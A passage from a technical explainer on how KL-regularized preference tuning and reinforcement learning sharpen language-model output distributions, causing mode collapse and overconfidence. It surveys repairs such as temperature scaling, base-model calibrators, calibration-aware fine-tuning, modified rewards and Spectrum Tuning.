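$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big]$$

The term *β* ln *Z* does not depend on *π*. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when *π* equals *π\**. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version of this proof, and the derivation of DPO starts from the same formula.

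In the example, one point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by e², or about 7.39. If coffee gets the point, its weight becomes 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43 against 0.4 for tea, which gives the 92% probability, since 4.43 / (4.43 + 0.4) = 0.92. If tea gets the point instead, its weight becomes 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96 against 0.6 for coffee, so tea's probability rises from 40% to 83% and it becomes the more likely answer.

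GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, rewrite the formula as a comparison between any two answers:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Tea becomes more likely than coffee once its reward exceeds coffee's by more than *β* ln(0.6/0.4), which is 0.20 points when *β* is 0.5 and 0.04 points when *β* is 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two good answers, one more likely under the reference model and the other with a higher reward. The formula predicted a switch from the first answer to the second at a *β* of 0.132, and the trained model switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

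The result therefore depends heavily on *β*. With one point of reward for coffee, the ideal share of coffee is 65% at a *β* of 5, 92% at 0.5 and 99.997% at 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two answers are otherwise equal, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a number with 44 digits.

If two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of *β*. This usually happens in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where every right answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 45% of the time and by a rare one 3% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. Training that removes the wrong answers leaves the common method at 94% and the rare one at 6%. Both have roughly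 doubled, but the model's output now looks much less varied.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior, the factor e^(*r*/*β*) as evidence and the ideal tuned model as the posterior. In the drinks example, the prior odds on coffee are 1.5 to 1, and the evidence multiplies them by 7.4, giving posterior odds of 11 to 1, or a probability of 92%.

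Korbak and colleagues use this to explain how the penalty preserves some variety by giving training a whole distribution as its target. Without the penalty, the model that maximizes reward puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

A Bayesian update that treats the reward as evidence is calibrated only if that evidence is about the truth and has the right strength. But the reward reflects what people like, and a small *β* exaggerates its strength as evidence. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if 80% of people prefer one answer to another, the odds in its favor are 4 to 1. At a *β* of 0.1, the update raises those odds to the tenth power, as if ten independent surveys had each found the same thing.

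Real training may not reach the Bayesian result, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the result describes what training approaches as it converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping early. Korbak and colleagues also point out that their account doesn't explain why the average reward during RLHF grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

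### When could temperature undo the change?

Training on reward adds an amount to the log-ratio between two options' probabilities that depends on their rewards, while temperature divides every log-ratio by the same constant. A single temperature therefore can't generally reverse the effect of training.

The model that went from 60% to 92% coffee would return to 60% at a temperature of 5.9. If the reference model gave its top answer to another question 90%, and that answer also gained a point, training would raise it to 98.5%. A temperature of 1.9 would bring that answer back to 90%, while 5.9 would lower it to 67%.

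There is one case in which a single temperature works perfectly. Suppose the reward rises with the logarithm of the reference probability, so that *r(y)* = *α* ln *π_ref(y)* plus a constant. The formula then reduces to

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

which is the reference distribution raised to a power. With *α* at 0.75 and *β* at 0.5, the exponent is 2.5, and coffee goes from 60% to 73%. A temperature of 2.5 raises the probabilities to the power 1/2.5 and restores 60% exactly, for this question and every other.

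If training has reversed which of two answers is more likely, adjusting the temperature cannot restore the original order, because no temperature changes which answer is more likely. If training has moved tea to 83%, raising the temperature can bring the two answers close to 50% each but cannot put coffee ahead again. Reversing the change requires dividing each answer's probability by e^(*r*/*β*), which takes either the rewards or the original model.

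Temperature may not restore the original probabilities of longer answers, because the formula applies to whole answers while a program applies temperature one token at a time. Suppose the reference model begins with "coffee" 60% of the time and continues in one of four equally likely ways. The other 40% of the time it begins with "tea" and always ends the same way. Each coffee answer then has a probability of 15%, and the tea answer has 40%. Raising these probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescaling them to total 100% reduces the combined share of the coffee answers to 26%. Applying a temperature of 2.5 at each token raises the chance of "coffee" as the first word only to 40%, below the original 60%.

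Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the same distinction in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They consider ordinary temperature scaling effective for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one token, but found that it soon filled longer texts with non-words.

Some gaps are also too wide for any available temperature setting to correct. When the prompt called for equally likely options, the tuned models that Jang and colleagues tested gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, and in some cases its log-probability was more than 14 nats above the alternative's. With a gap of 14 nats, that option would still be about 1,100 times as likely as the alternative at a temperature of 2. Reducing the odds to 2 to 1 would take a temperature of about 20.

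### People like typical text

There is evidence that human ratings partly behave like the reward in the case where temperature works. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar, predictable text. Psychologists have found related tendencies in other settings. People come to like things they have seen often, and they judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better.

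Zhang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight *α* was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a weight of 0.57 means that if one answer's tokens are on average twice as probable as the other's, people prefer it about 60% of the time.

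This explanation would apply even if the reward model predicted the ratings perfectly, because the bias is in the ratings themselves. The bias matters most when many answers are equally good, as with jokes or stories, because even a slight preference for conventional answers then determines which one raters choose.

I would be an overstatement, though, to call the whole of *α* a bias.

The test held correctness constant but not clarity, grammar or completeness, and a base model may well give higher probability to text that is better in those respects. The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula for the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, which is far larger in magnitude for long texts. The sign of the effect is well supported in this dataset, but how much sharpening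 it causes is unknown.

### Preference collapse

Training tends to exaggerate whatever preferences people have, even if they have no taste for typical text. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) called the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which the model virtually ignores the minority's view. In their simplest example, which has no KL penalty, 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. The reward model correctly scores the majority's choice slightly higher, and the model that maximizes reward gives that answer every time.

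Slocum and colleagues worked out what happens with the penalty. If a share *p* of people prefer answer *y* to the only alternative, the ideal tuned model gives *y* a probability proportional to *π_ref(y)* × *p*^(1/*β*). They report that *β* is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises people's preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. The table shows how often the ideal model would give the preferred answer, if the reference model gave both answers equally often:

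| People who prefer the answer | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The model's shares match people's only when *β* is 1 and the reference model gives both answers the same probability. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from their Llama 2 reference model and found that one answer was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect that length is part of the reason. If every token has a probability of 80%, an answer of 20 tokens is about 87 times as probable as one of 40.

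This also shows that matching the proportions of raters' preferences is only sometimes a good goal. It makes sense for a choice between coffee and tea, or between two political opinions. It makes much less sense for a choice between two particular paragraphs, and none for facts. If 80% of raters prefer the correct answer and 20% fall for a wrong one, the model shouldn't give the wrong answer a fifth of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept this point. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time. Where disagreement is just noise, exaggerating the majority's view cancels out individual mistakes, as a majority vote does.

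Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the reward term and says the penalty only resists it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability, though in the 80% example that probability is one in a million.

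The algebra is the same in all three papers, and it suggests that the reward is more to blame than the penalty, since the collapse would be total without the penalty. But Slocum and colleagues have identified a flaw in the penalty, which rewards both variety and answers that are probable under the reference model. Because *β* controls both, a developer who loosens the tie to the reference model also gives up variety. Both Xiao and colleagues and GX-Chen and colleagues report that replacing the KL divergence with a different measure of distance doesn't solve the problem.

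Preference collapse is about what people like, so it doesn't explain overconfidence about facts on its own. In their 2025 paper on calibration, Xiao and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any case in which the model favors the preferred answer more strongly than people do. They think this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions.

The best support for this step comes from an experiment by Slocum and colleagues. They trained the same SFT version of Mistral 7B on the same preference data several times, changing only how much the objective rewarded variety. Ordinary DPO made calibration on MMLU and TruthfulQA clearly worse than after SFT. With more weight on variety, calibration became better than the SFT model's at similar accuracy. So the sharpening built into the objective seems to cause overconfidence on exam questions, at least in this small model.

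### Why pretraining favors calibration and reward doesn't

The explanations so far assume that the base model is well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why base models are well calibrated, even about the meaning of whole answers.

If a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. This change is simple, and pretraining rewards any change that lowers the loss, so a well-trained base model should already have learned to correct this kind of miscalibration.

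The full argument has several steps, with different levels of support:

- **Proved:** a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence, would lower its loss. The proof works for any proper loss, and an approximate version covers models that are nearly calibrated.
- **Assumed:** pretraining has already found every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. An earlier theorem about idealized training gives this partial support.
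- **Partly proved:** the adjustment is easy when the model can tell, at each point in an answer, how likely it is to end up at its most common answer. The theorem says that a small addition to the model could then carry out the adjustment. It doesn't say that training would find it.
- **Tested but not proved:** base models are calibrated where they can predict the spread of their own answers from the question alone. The experiments with Qwen2.5 adapters agree with this.

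Strictly, the argument also applies only to questions like those in the training data, and only to the model's confidence in its top answer, not its whole distribution over answers. A full distribution can be wrong in too many ways for a model to learn to correct them all, so the theory doesn't guarantee that a base model will reproduce, for example, the spread of opinions in a survey.

Reward provides none of this pressure, even when it depends on the truth alone. Imagine 100 questions that look alike to a model, with A the right answer to 60 of them and B to the other 40. The model earns 1 point for each right answer and says A with probability *q*. Its average reward is

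$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

which is highest when *q* is 1. The model should always say A, with complete confidence, and be wrong 40% of the time. Log loss on the same questions is lowest when *q* is 0.6. If the model starts at 60% and has a KL penalty with a *β* of 0.1, the ideal value of *q* is 92%.

The example, which involves no human preferences, suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can cause overconfidence for the same reason as RLHF. The theory from Nakkiran and colleagues gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule it out.

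Staying close to the reference model could in principle protect calibration. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) proves that the KL divergence between two models limits how much their expected calibration errors (ECE) can differ, but the bound is very loose. Raising the probability of coffee from 60% to 92% produces a divergence of 0.26 nats, for which the bound allows an ECE difference of 1.4, even though ECE cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing a difference below 0.1 would require a divergence below 0.00125 nats.

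The preference-tuning objective favors less varied output, whereas SFT uses log loss, so its errors have no built-in direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models after SFT could be either less or more varied than their target, depending on the model and the data. SFT on narrow or repetitive data can also do harm that the reward formulas don't describe.

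### Which effects do these explanations cover?

Of these changes, the loss of variety best fits the sharpening explanation. GPT-4o always chose the option that the prompt assigned 70%, as extreme sharpening would produce, since raising the probabilities in a 70/30 split to the tenth power and renormalizing gives the likelier option 99.98%. Sharpening can also magnify a slight preference for one number, though it can't create a preference among equally likely numbers. If a base model picks 7 with a probability of 15% and each of ten other numbers with a probability of 8.5%, an exponent of 6 raises the probability of 7 to 75%.

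Overconfidence in direct answers is also consistent with both sharpening and the loss of the pressure that kept the base model calibrated. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues accounts for the underconfidence of base models that reason step by step, which doesn't come from reward. The confidence a model states in words depends on which wordings earn reward, so the penalty that reward models place on hedging explains it more directly.

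The formula only partly explains why tuned models predict ordinary text worse. If people say "coffee" 60% of the time, a model whose probability for it rises from 60% to 92% goes from a perplexity of 2.0 to 2.9 on their choices. But the RLHF objective covers only the model's own answers to a set of prompts, so the formula doesn't predict what happens on news articles or encyclopedia pages. Any damage there has to spread through the parameters that all tasks share, and no theory described here predicts how far it spreads. The formula also doesn't predict changes in in-context steerability, because it treats each prompt separately and doesn't describe how a model should respond to new examples.

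None of the explanations directly predicts illegal chess moves. If a reward model scores a legal and an illegal move equally, the ratio of their probabilities shouldn't change. Sharpening would make illegal moves rarer, provided the base model already knows the rules fairly well. A legal move with a probability of 50% is 50 times as likely as an illegal one with 1%, and sharpening with an exponent of 2.5 would make it almost 18,000 times as likely. If chat tuning does make models break the rules more often, the reward itself is a less likely cause than the chat format, forgotten chess knowledge or some other side effect of training.

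## What restores calibration and fidelity, and at what cost?

Calibration is easy to restore on familiar kinds of questions. Fitting a single number to questions with known answers can remove most of a tuned model's overconfidence without changing its answers. Methods meant to work on unfamiliar questions too are less reliable. Restoring fidelity to distributions requires new training on a different kind of data. The best-tested version of this training starts again from the base model and leaves out much of the usual chat training.

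### One temperature, or one for each token

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. A developer gives the tuned model questions with known answers, finds the temperature that minimizes the log loss of its probabilities, and uses that temperature whenever the model's confidence is needed. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's early RLHF models looked badly calibrated at first, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. With two options, that setting lowers a probability of 95% to 76% without changing the model's choice. One setting could work this well only if tuning had sharpened most of the probabilities by a similar amount.

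The method still works on newer models if the fitting questions resemble the test questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, report that fitting a temperature to labeled data cut ECE on MMLU from 0.108 to 0.015 for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.238 to 0.052 for Gemma 3 27B.

Temperature scaling does much worse when the temperature is fitted on questions from another domain. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four tuned models on multiple-choice questions. Temperatures fitted to similar questions gave an ECE between 0.02 and 0.06. Two of the four models were worse calibrated with temperatures from another domain than with no correction, and Llama 3.1 Tulu's ECE rose from 0.178 to 0.251.

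This is partly because the fitted temperature depends on how accurate the model was on the questions used to fit it. Suppose a model is 95% confident in every answer but is right 80% of the time on one test and 40% on another. A temperature that lowers its confidence to 80% corrects its overconfidence on the first test but leaves it 40 points overconfident on the second.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, let the temperature vary from token to token. They added one layer to the network, which reads the model's internal state and outputs a temperature for the next token. They trained this layer on ordinary instructions and answers. When the model's top choice matched the actual next token, the loss favored confidence in it, and when it didn't, the loss favored equal probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The order of the candidates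 never changes, so accuracy stays the same. These are the ECE values for two tuned models:

| Test | Llama 2 7B, none | Llama 2 7B, one temperature | Llama 2 7B, per token | Qwen 7B, none | Qwen 7B, one temperature | Qwen 7B, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

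The single temperature looks weak here because the researchers fitted it to the same instruction data, in which few tokens state a fact. The per-token version worked much better with that data, though it barely helped Qwen on TriviaQA.

A lower ECE also did not always mean better forecasts. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on TriviaQA, a single temperature and a per-token temperature both reduced ECE from 0.150 to a little over 0.06. The single temperature improved the Brier score from 0.200 to 0.185, but the per-token version left it at 0.200, probably because it made the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

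### Borrowing the base model's confidence

If the base model is well calibrated, a system can use the tuned model to write the answer and the base model to estimate how likely that answer is to be right. BaseCal, from Tan and colleagues, works this way. In its full version, the base model processes the question and the tuned model's answer, and the average probability it gives to the answer's tokens becomes the confidence. Nobody has to supply correct answers, but every answer needs a pass through a second model of the same size.

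A cheaper version imitates the base model. The researchers trained a linear map from the tuned model's final internal state to the base model's, using only questions and the tuned model's own answers. The base model's output layer then turns the mapped state into probabilities. These are the ECE values for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test | No correction | Temperature fitted to labeled answers | BaseCal, full | BaseCal, linear map |
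|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.093 | 0.187 | 0.209 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.046 | 0.246 | 0.249 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.091 | 0.296 | 0.313 |

Across three models and these five tests, the average ECE was 0.370 with no correction, 0.164 with the full version of BaseCal and 0.186 with its linear map. A temperature fitted to labeled answers did better, at 0.087, but BaseCal carries over better to new questions. Tan and colleagues fitted each method on one of the four free-answer tests and used it on another. For Llama, the ECE with a single temperature was on average 0.089 higher than on the test it was fitted on, while the ECE with the linear map was no higher.

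An ECE of 0.2 or 0.3 is still poor, possibly because of how BaseCal measures confidence. It averages over all the tokens in an answer, so if the base model assigns a low probability to the tuned model's phrasing, confidence would fall for right and wrong answers alike. On TriviaQA the lowered confidence may happen to be close to the model's accuracy, but on tests where the model is right less often, the same reduction would leave confidence too high.

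Tan and colleagues also tried accepting only answers above a confidence threshold. The accepted answers were more accurate with BaseCal at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.95. But they compared methods at equal thresholds, not equal numbers of accepted answers, and a method that lowers confidence overall leaves fewer answers above a given threshold.

DiCal, from Luo and colleagues, uses the base model only once, to choose a temperature. These figures come from an earlier version of the paper, which calls the method Dual-Align. The base and tuned models process the same unlabeled multiple-choice questions, and the researchers convert each layer's internal state into probabilities for the options. When the models chose the same answer, their layers mostly agreed too, and the tuned model was just more confident at the end. When they chose different answers, their probabilities diverged abruptly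 at some middle layer.

Copying the base model's final confidence makes sense only in the first case, because in the second the base model's confidence is in a different answer. DiCal therefore also compares how each model's support for its answer is spread over the layers after the split, and looks for the temperature that makes the two spreads similar. This comparison gets more weight on questions where the split is sharper.

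| ECE on MMLU | No correction | DiCal | Temperature fitted to labeled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Without using any labels, DiCal performed nearly as well as the labeled version, and it adds no overhead once the temperature is set. It still produces only one temperature, so there is little reason to expect that temperature to transfer better than others do.

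Both methods need the base model's weights, so outsiders can't apply either method to closed models, or to open ones released without a base version, such as Qwen3 32B. More broadly, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that if good chat answers and fidelity to distributions conflict too deeply for one model to provide both, developers could train a specialist for each and choose between them, or combine their strengths when answering.

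### Retraining the tuned model

In their 2025 paper on calibration, Xiao and colleagues changed the tuned model itself. Their method needed only that model and 3,000 multiple-choice questions with answers, from MMLU, a medical test and a science test, and not the base model. In the basic version of their calibration-aware fine-tuning, they train the model on these questions five times to give the letter of the right answer a high probability.

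The regularized version also trains the model to predict the words of the question, and it adds a calibration target. Each pass has four steps:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top option.
2. Measure the accuracy in each bin. If the model is right on 70% of the questions in its 90–100% bin, then 70% becomes the target for its top option on all of them.
3. Set targets for the other options from the model's current probabilities, adjusted so that all the targets add up to one.
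4. Train the model on the ordinary loss plus the squared distance from the targets, then start again with its new confidences.

The table shows ECE and accuracy on 2,000 other questions from the same three sources.

| Tuned model | ECE before | ECE, one temperature | ECE, basic | ECE, regularized | Accuracy before | Accuracy, basic | Accuracy, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62% | 64% | 83% |
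| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43% | 45% | 60% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62% | 66% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63% | 65% | 83% |

The paper's main result, a drop in ECE to between 2.39% and 6.51%, comes from the basic version, which has no calibration term despite its name. Xiao and colleagues found that adding one made little difference and reported the results without it, so the best calibration came from ordinary SFT on correct answers. They think the new subject knowledge greatly reduces the model's confidence in its wrong answers and only slightly raises its confidence in correct ones.

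The retrained models lost little chat ability. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred their answers to the original models' in 46% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. But the method's lead over a single temperature depends on how error is measured. When the researchers counted the probabilities of every option, not just the chosen one, the single temperature had the lower error on all four models.

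The regularized version's accuracy gain of about 20 points is surprisingly large for 3,000 questions. It did not carry over to ARC-Challenge, a different science test, where Tulu scored 80% after either version. The model seems to have learned something specific to the three question sources.

### The two regimes

Xiao and colleagues explain the regularized version's higher ECE with a theory of two "regimes". They define an ideal model, the most accurate one that has an ECE of exactly zero:

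$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathrm{ACC}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{ECE}(\pi)=0$$

The ideal model's accuracy is the threshold between two regimes. A model below it is "calibratable", meaning it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Some calibration error has to remain in the "non-calibratable" regime above it. In both regimes, the theory caps expected calibration error (ECE) at twice the gap between the model's accuracy and the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, a model with 50% accuracy can have an ECE of up to 0.20. Models with a higher ECE fall outside both regimes, and the researchers consider them poorly trained and easy to improve.

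Nobody knows what the ideal model is or how accurate it would be. Xiao and colleagues say that it depends on the current state of language models, and they leave finding the threshold as an open problem. They infer that their models were below the threshold because fine-tuning calibrated them without hurting accuracy. Since this inference relies on the result of fine-tuning, the theory is hard to use to predict whether a repair will work.

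The definition also has a more basic problem, which is that a model can always reach an ECE of zero without changing any answers, by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. An ECE of zero is therefore possible at any level of accuracy, so no model can be above the threshold. The theorems allow this solution because they assume that a model can represent any probabilities. The trade-off that Xiao and colleagues saw in training may be real, but it comes from their training method and does not limit what a calibrated model can achieve.

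### The 2026 bilevel method

Jin and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, wanted a repair that would survive a change of domain. Their method, CALM, gives every token in the vocabulary its own temperature and its own fixed bonus or penalty. Training then has two levels, one inside the other, which is why they call it bilevel:

- The inner level trains the model to predict the right answers with these adjustments in place.
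- The outer level changes the adjustments to make the model's predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible. It needs no labels.

Optimizing the outer level alone would lead the model to guess uniformly, but the inner level prevents this by requiring the model to fit the right answers. An exact solution would require second derivatives for billions of parameters. CALM instead takes a few ordinary training steps to estimate how well the model could fit the answers, and penalizes it for fitting them less well than that.

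The outer goal does not include accuracy. Spreading out an overconfident model's predictions should make it well calibrated at some point, but the spreading may continue past that point. Jin and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the lowest ECE while keeping accuracy above 80% of its original level.

They trained the models on general instructions and tested them on multiple-choice questions:

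| Tuned model | ECE before | ECE, one temperature | ECE, calibration-aware fine-tuning | ECE, CALM | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

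CALM was the only method in the table that improved calibration in all four models, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy by eight points and Tulu's average score on five other benchmarks by almost six. Results for those two models also varied noticeably between training runs. The benefit was smaller on free-text answers. When models were trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the average ECE of sampled answers fell from 0.085 to 0.067. When labeled questions of the right kind were available, fitting a single temperature to them calibrated all four models better than CALM did.

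In the same paper, Jin and colleagues repeated the earlier method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, on the same four models, with training and test questions from the same sources. They got an ECE of about 0.24 on each model, far above the 0.024 to 0.065 reported in the 2025 paper. The set-ups differed in batch size, the number of trainable parameters, and the number and mix of questions. Zhu and colleagues had already found that repeated passes over a small dataset can make a model overconfident, so the method may work only under fairly narrow conditions.

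### Changing the reward

Developers can also try to prevent the damage during reinforcement learning. Leng and colleagues found that the reward models they tested gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, even when the answers were bad. To improve the calibration of the confidence that models state in words, they tried two changes to PPO, neither of which requires a set of known correct answers.

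For the first change, the researchers retrained an existing reward model. They took pairs of preferred and rejected answers and made two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence rating and one with a low rating. They then trained the model to favor the high rating on preferred answers and the low rating on rejected ones.

The second change leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence rating before scoring the answer, then compares the score *r̂* with a running average *r̄* of recent scores. With the stated confidence *s* on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

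$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8. These are the ECE values of stated confidence for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first:

| Test | Ordinary PPO | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
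| SciQ | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| GSM8K | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

The changes did little harm to chat performance, with scores on two chat benchmarks staying close to those of ordinary PPO. But they helped little on the hard tests, where the model was still far too confident. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC stayed below 0.6 with either change, so the model's confidence ratings remained a weak guide to which answers were right. Ordinary PPO had also not consistently worsened calibration in the first place. It raised ECE above the SFT model's on five of six tests for Mistral 7B, but on only two of six for Llama.

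The adjusted reward also has a flaw that limits how much it could improve calibration. It is linear in the stated confidence *s*, so it never favors an intermediate value such as 60%. The model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% if an answer is likely to score even slightly above average, and 0% if it is likely to score slightly below average.

A proper score removes this flaw. Suppose a model states a probability *p* for an event that happens with probability *p\**, and let *y* be 1 if it happens and 0 if not. With a reward of 1 − (*p* − *y*)², which is based on the Brier score, the expected reward is

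$$1-(p-p^*)^2-p^*(1-p^*)$$

which is highest when *p* equals *p\**. If the true probability is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average and stating 100% earns only 0.60.

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two judge models this way. Each model read two answers to a prompt and predicted the share of people who would prefer the second. Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated these people, labeling the training data while playing different personas. Training used a single vote for each of 50,000 prompts.

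| Judge | ECE, prompted with reasoning | ECE, token probabilities at a fitted temperature | ECE, Brier reward | Brier score, prompted with reasoning | Brier score, Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.145 | 0.095 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.169 | 0.153 | 0.102 | 0.197 | 0.110 |

Gemma's forecasts became much better, although its ECE didn't improve. It agreed with the majority on 87% of pairs, up from 79%, so the gain came from distinguishing the cases better. A logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, did worse than the Brier reward for both models.

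The results are encouraging for judges, but they don't test a chatbot that rates its own answers. To train such a chatbot, a developer could give one point for a right answer and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. If the model is right with probability *a*, its expected reward is highest when it states *a* as its confidence. That reward is *a* − *a*(1 − *a*), or *a*², which rises with *a*, so this scheme rewards both accuracy and calibration.

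With a logarithmic penalty, the model could sometimes score higher by deliberately answering wrong. If it gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right and honestly stated 50% confidence, it would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. It could score 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Even an ideal proper reward calibrates only the probability the model states. Li and colleagues prove that the best policy always states the same probability for the same prompt, because any variation lowers the expected reward. The distribution of outputs therefore collapses onto that number.

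### Training on whole distributions

Sorensen and colleagues targeted fidelity directly with Spectrum Tuning, a form of SFT. Each training example comes from one source that produces varied outputs, such as one person's survey answers, poems of a certain type, or draws from a probability distribution. The example describes the task, then lists many outputs from that source in random order. Training computes the loss only on the outputs and makes one pass through about 39,000 examples.

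This should work because of the order of the parts. When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description, so log loss rewards it for spreading its probability over all the outputs that fit it. Each further output gives the model more evidence about the particular source, and adjusting to that evidence lowers its loss. The researchers left the description out of a fifth of the examples, so the model also had to learn from outputs alone. Training for only one pass through the data limits the overconfidence that repetition can cause.

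They started from the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested the resulting models on tasks from sources not in the training data.

| Measure | Against the base model | Against the usual tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, multiple choice | Lower in 14 of 15 comparisons, 1 tie | Lower in all 15 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | Better in 3, equal in 10, worse in 2 | Mixed |
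| Log loss, free text | Mostly equal | Lower in nearly all |
| Distance from a target distribution | Better in 10 of 21, equal in 10, worse in 1 | Better in all 21 |

In the number game, Spectrum Tuning lowered the base Gemma's log loss from 0.71 to 0.64, below the 0.69 from always guessing 50%.

The gain over the base models is largest when the prompt has no examples. With just a description, the new models put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about half for the base models. On requests such as naming a car brand, 100 replies from the new models contained 37 different valid answers on average, about six times as many as from the base models and three times as many as from the usual tuned models. With a description and three examples, the lead over the base models shrank to 49 different valid answers against 44.

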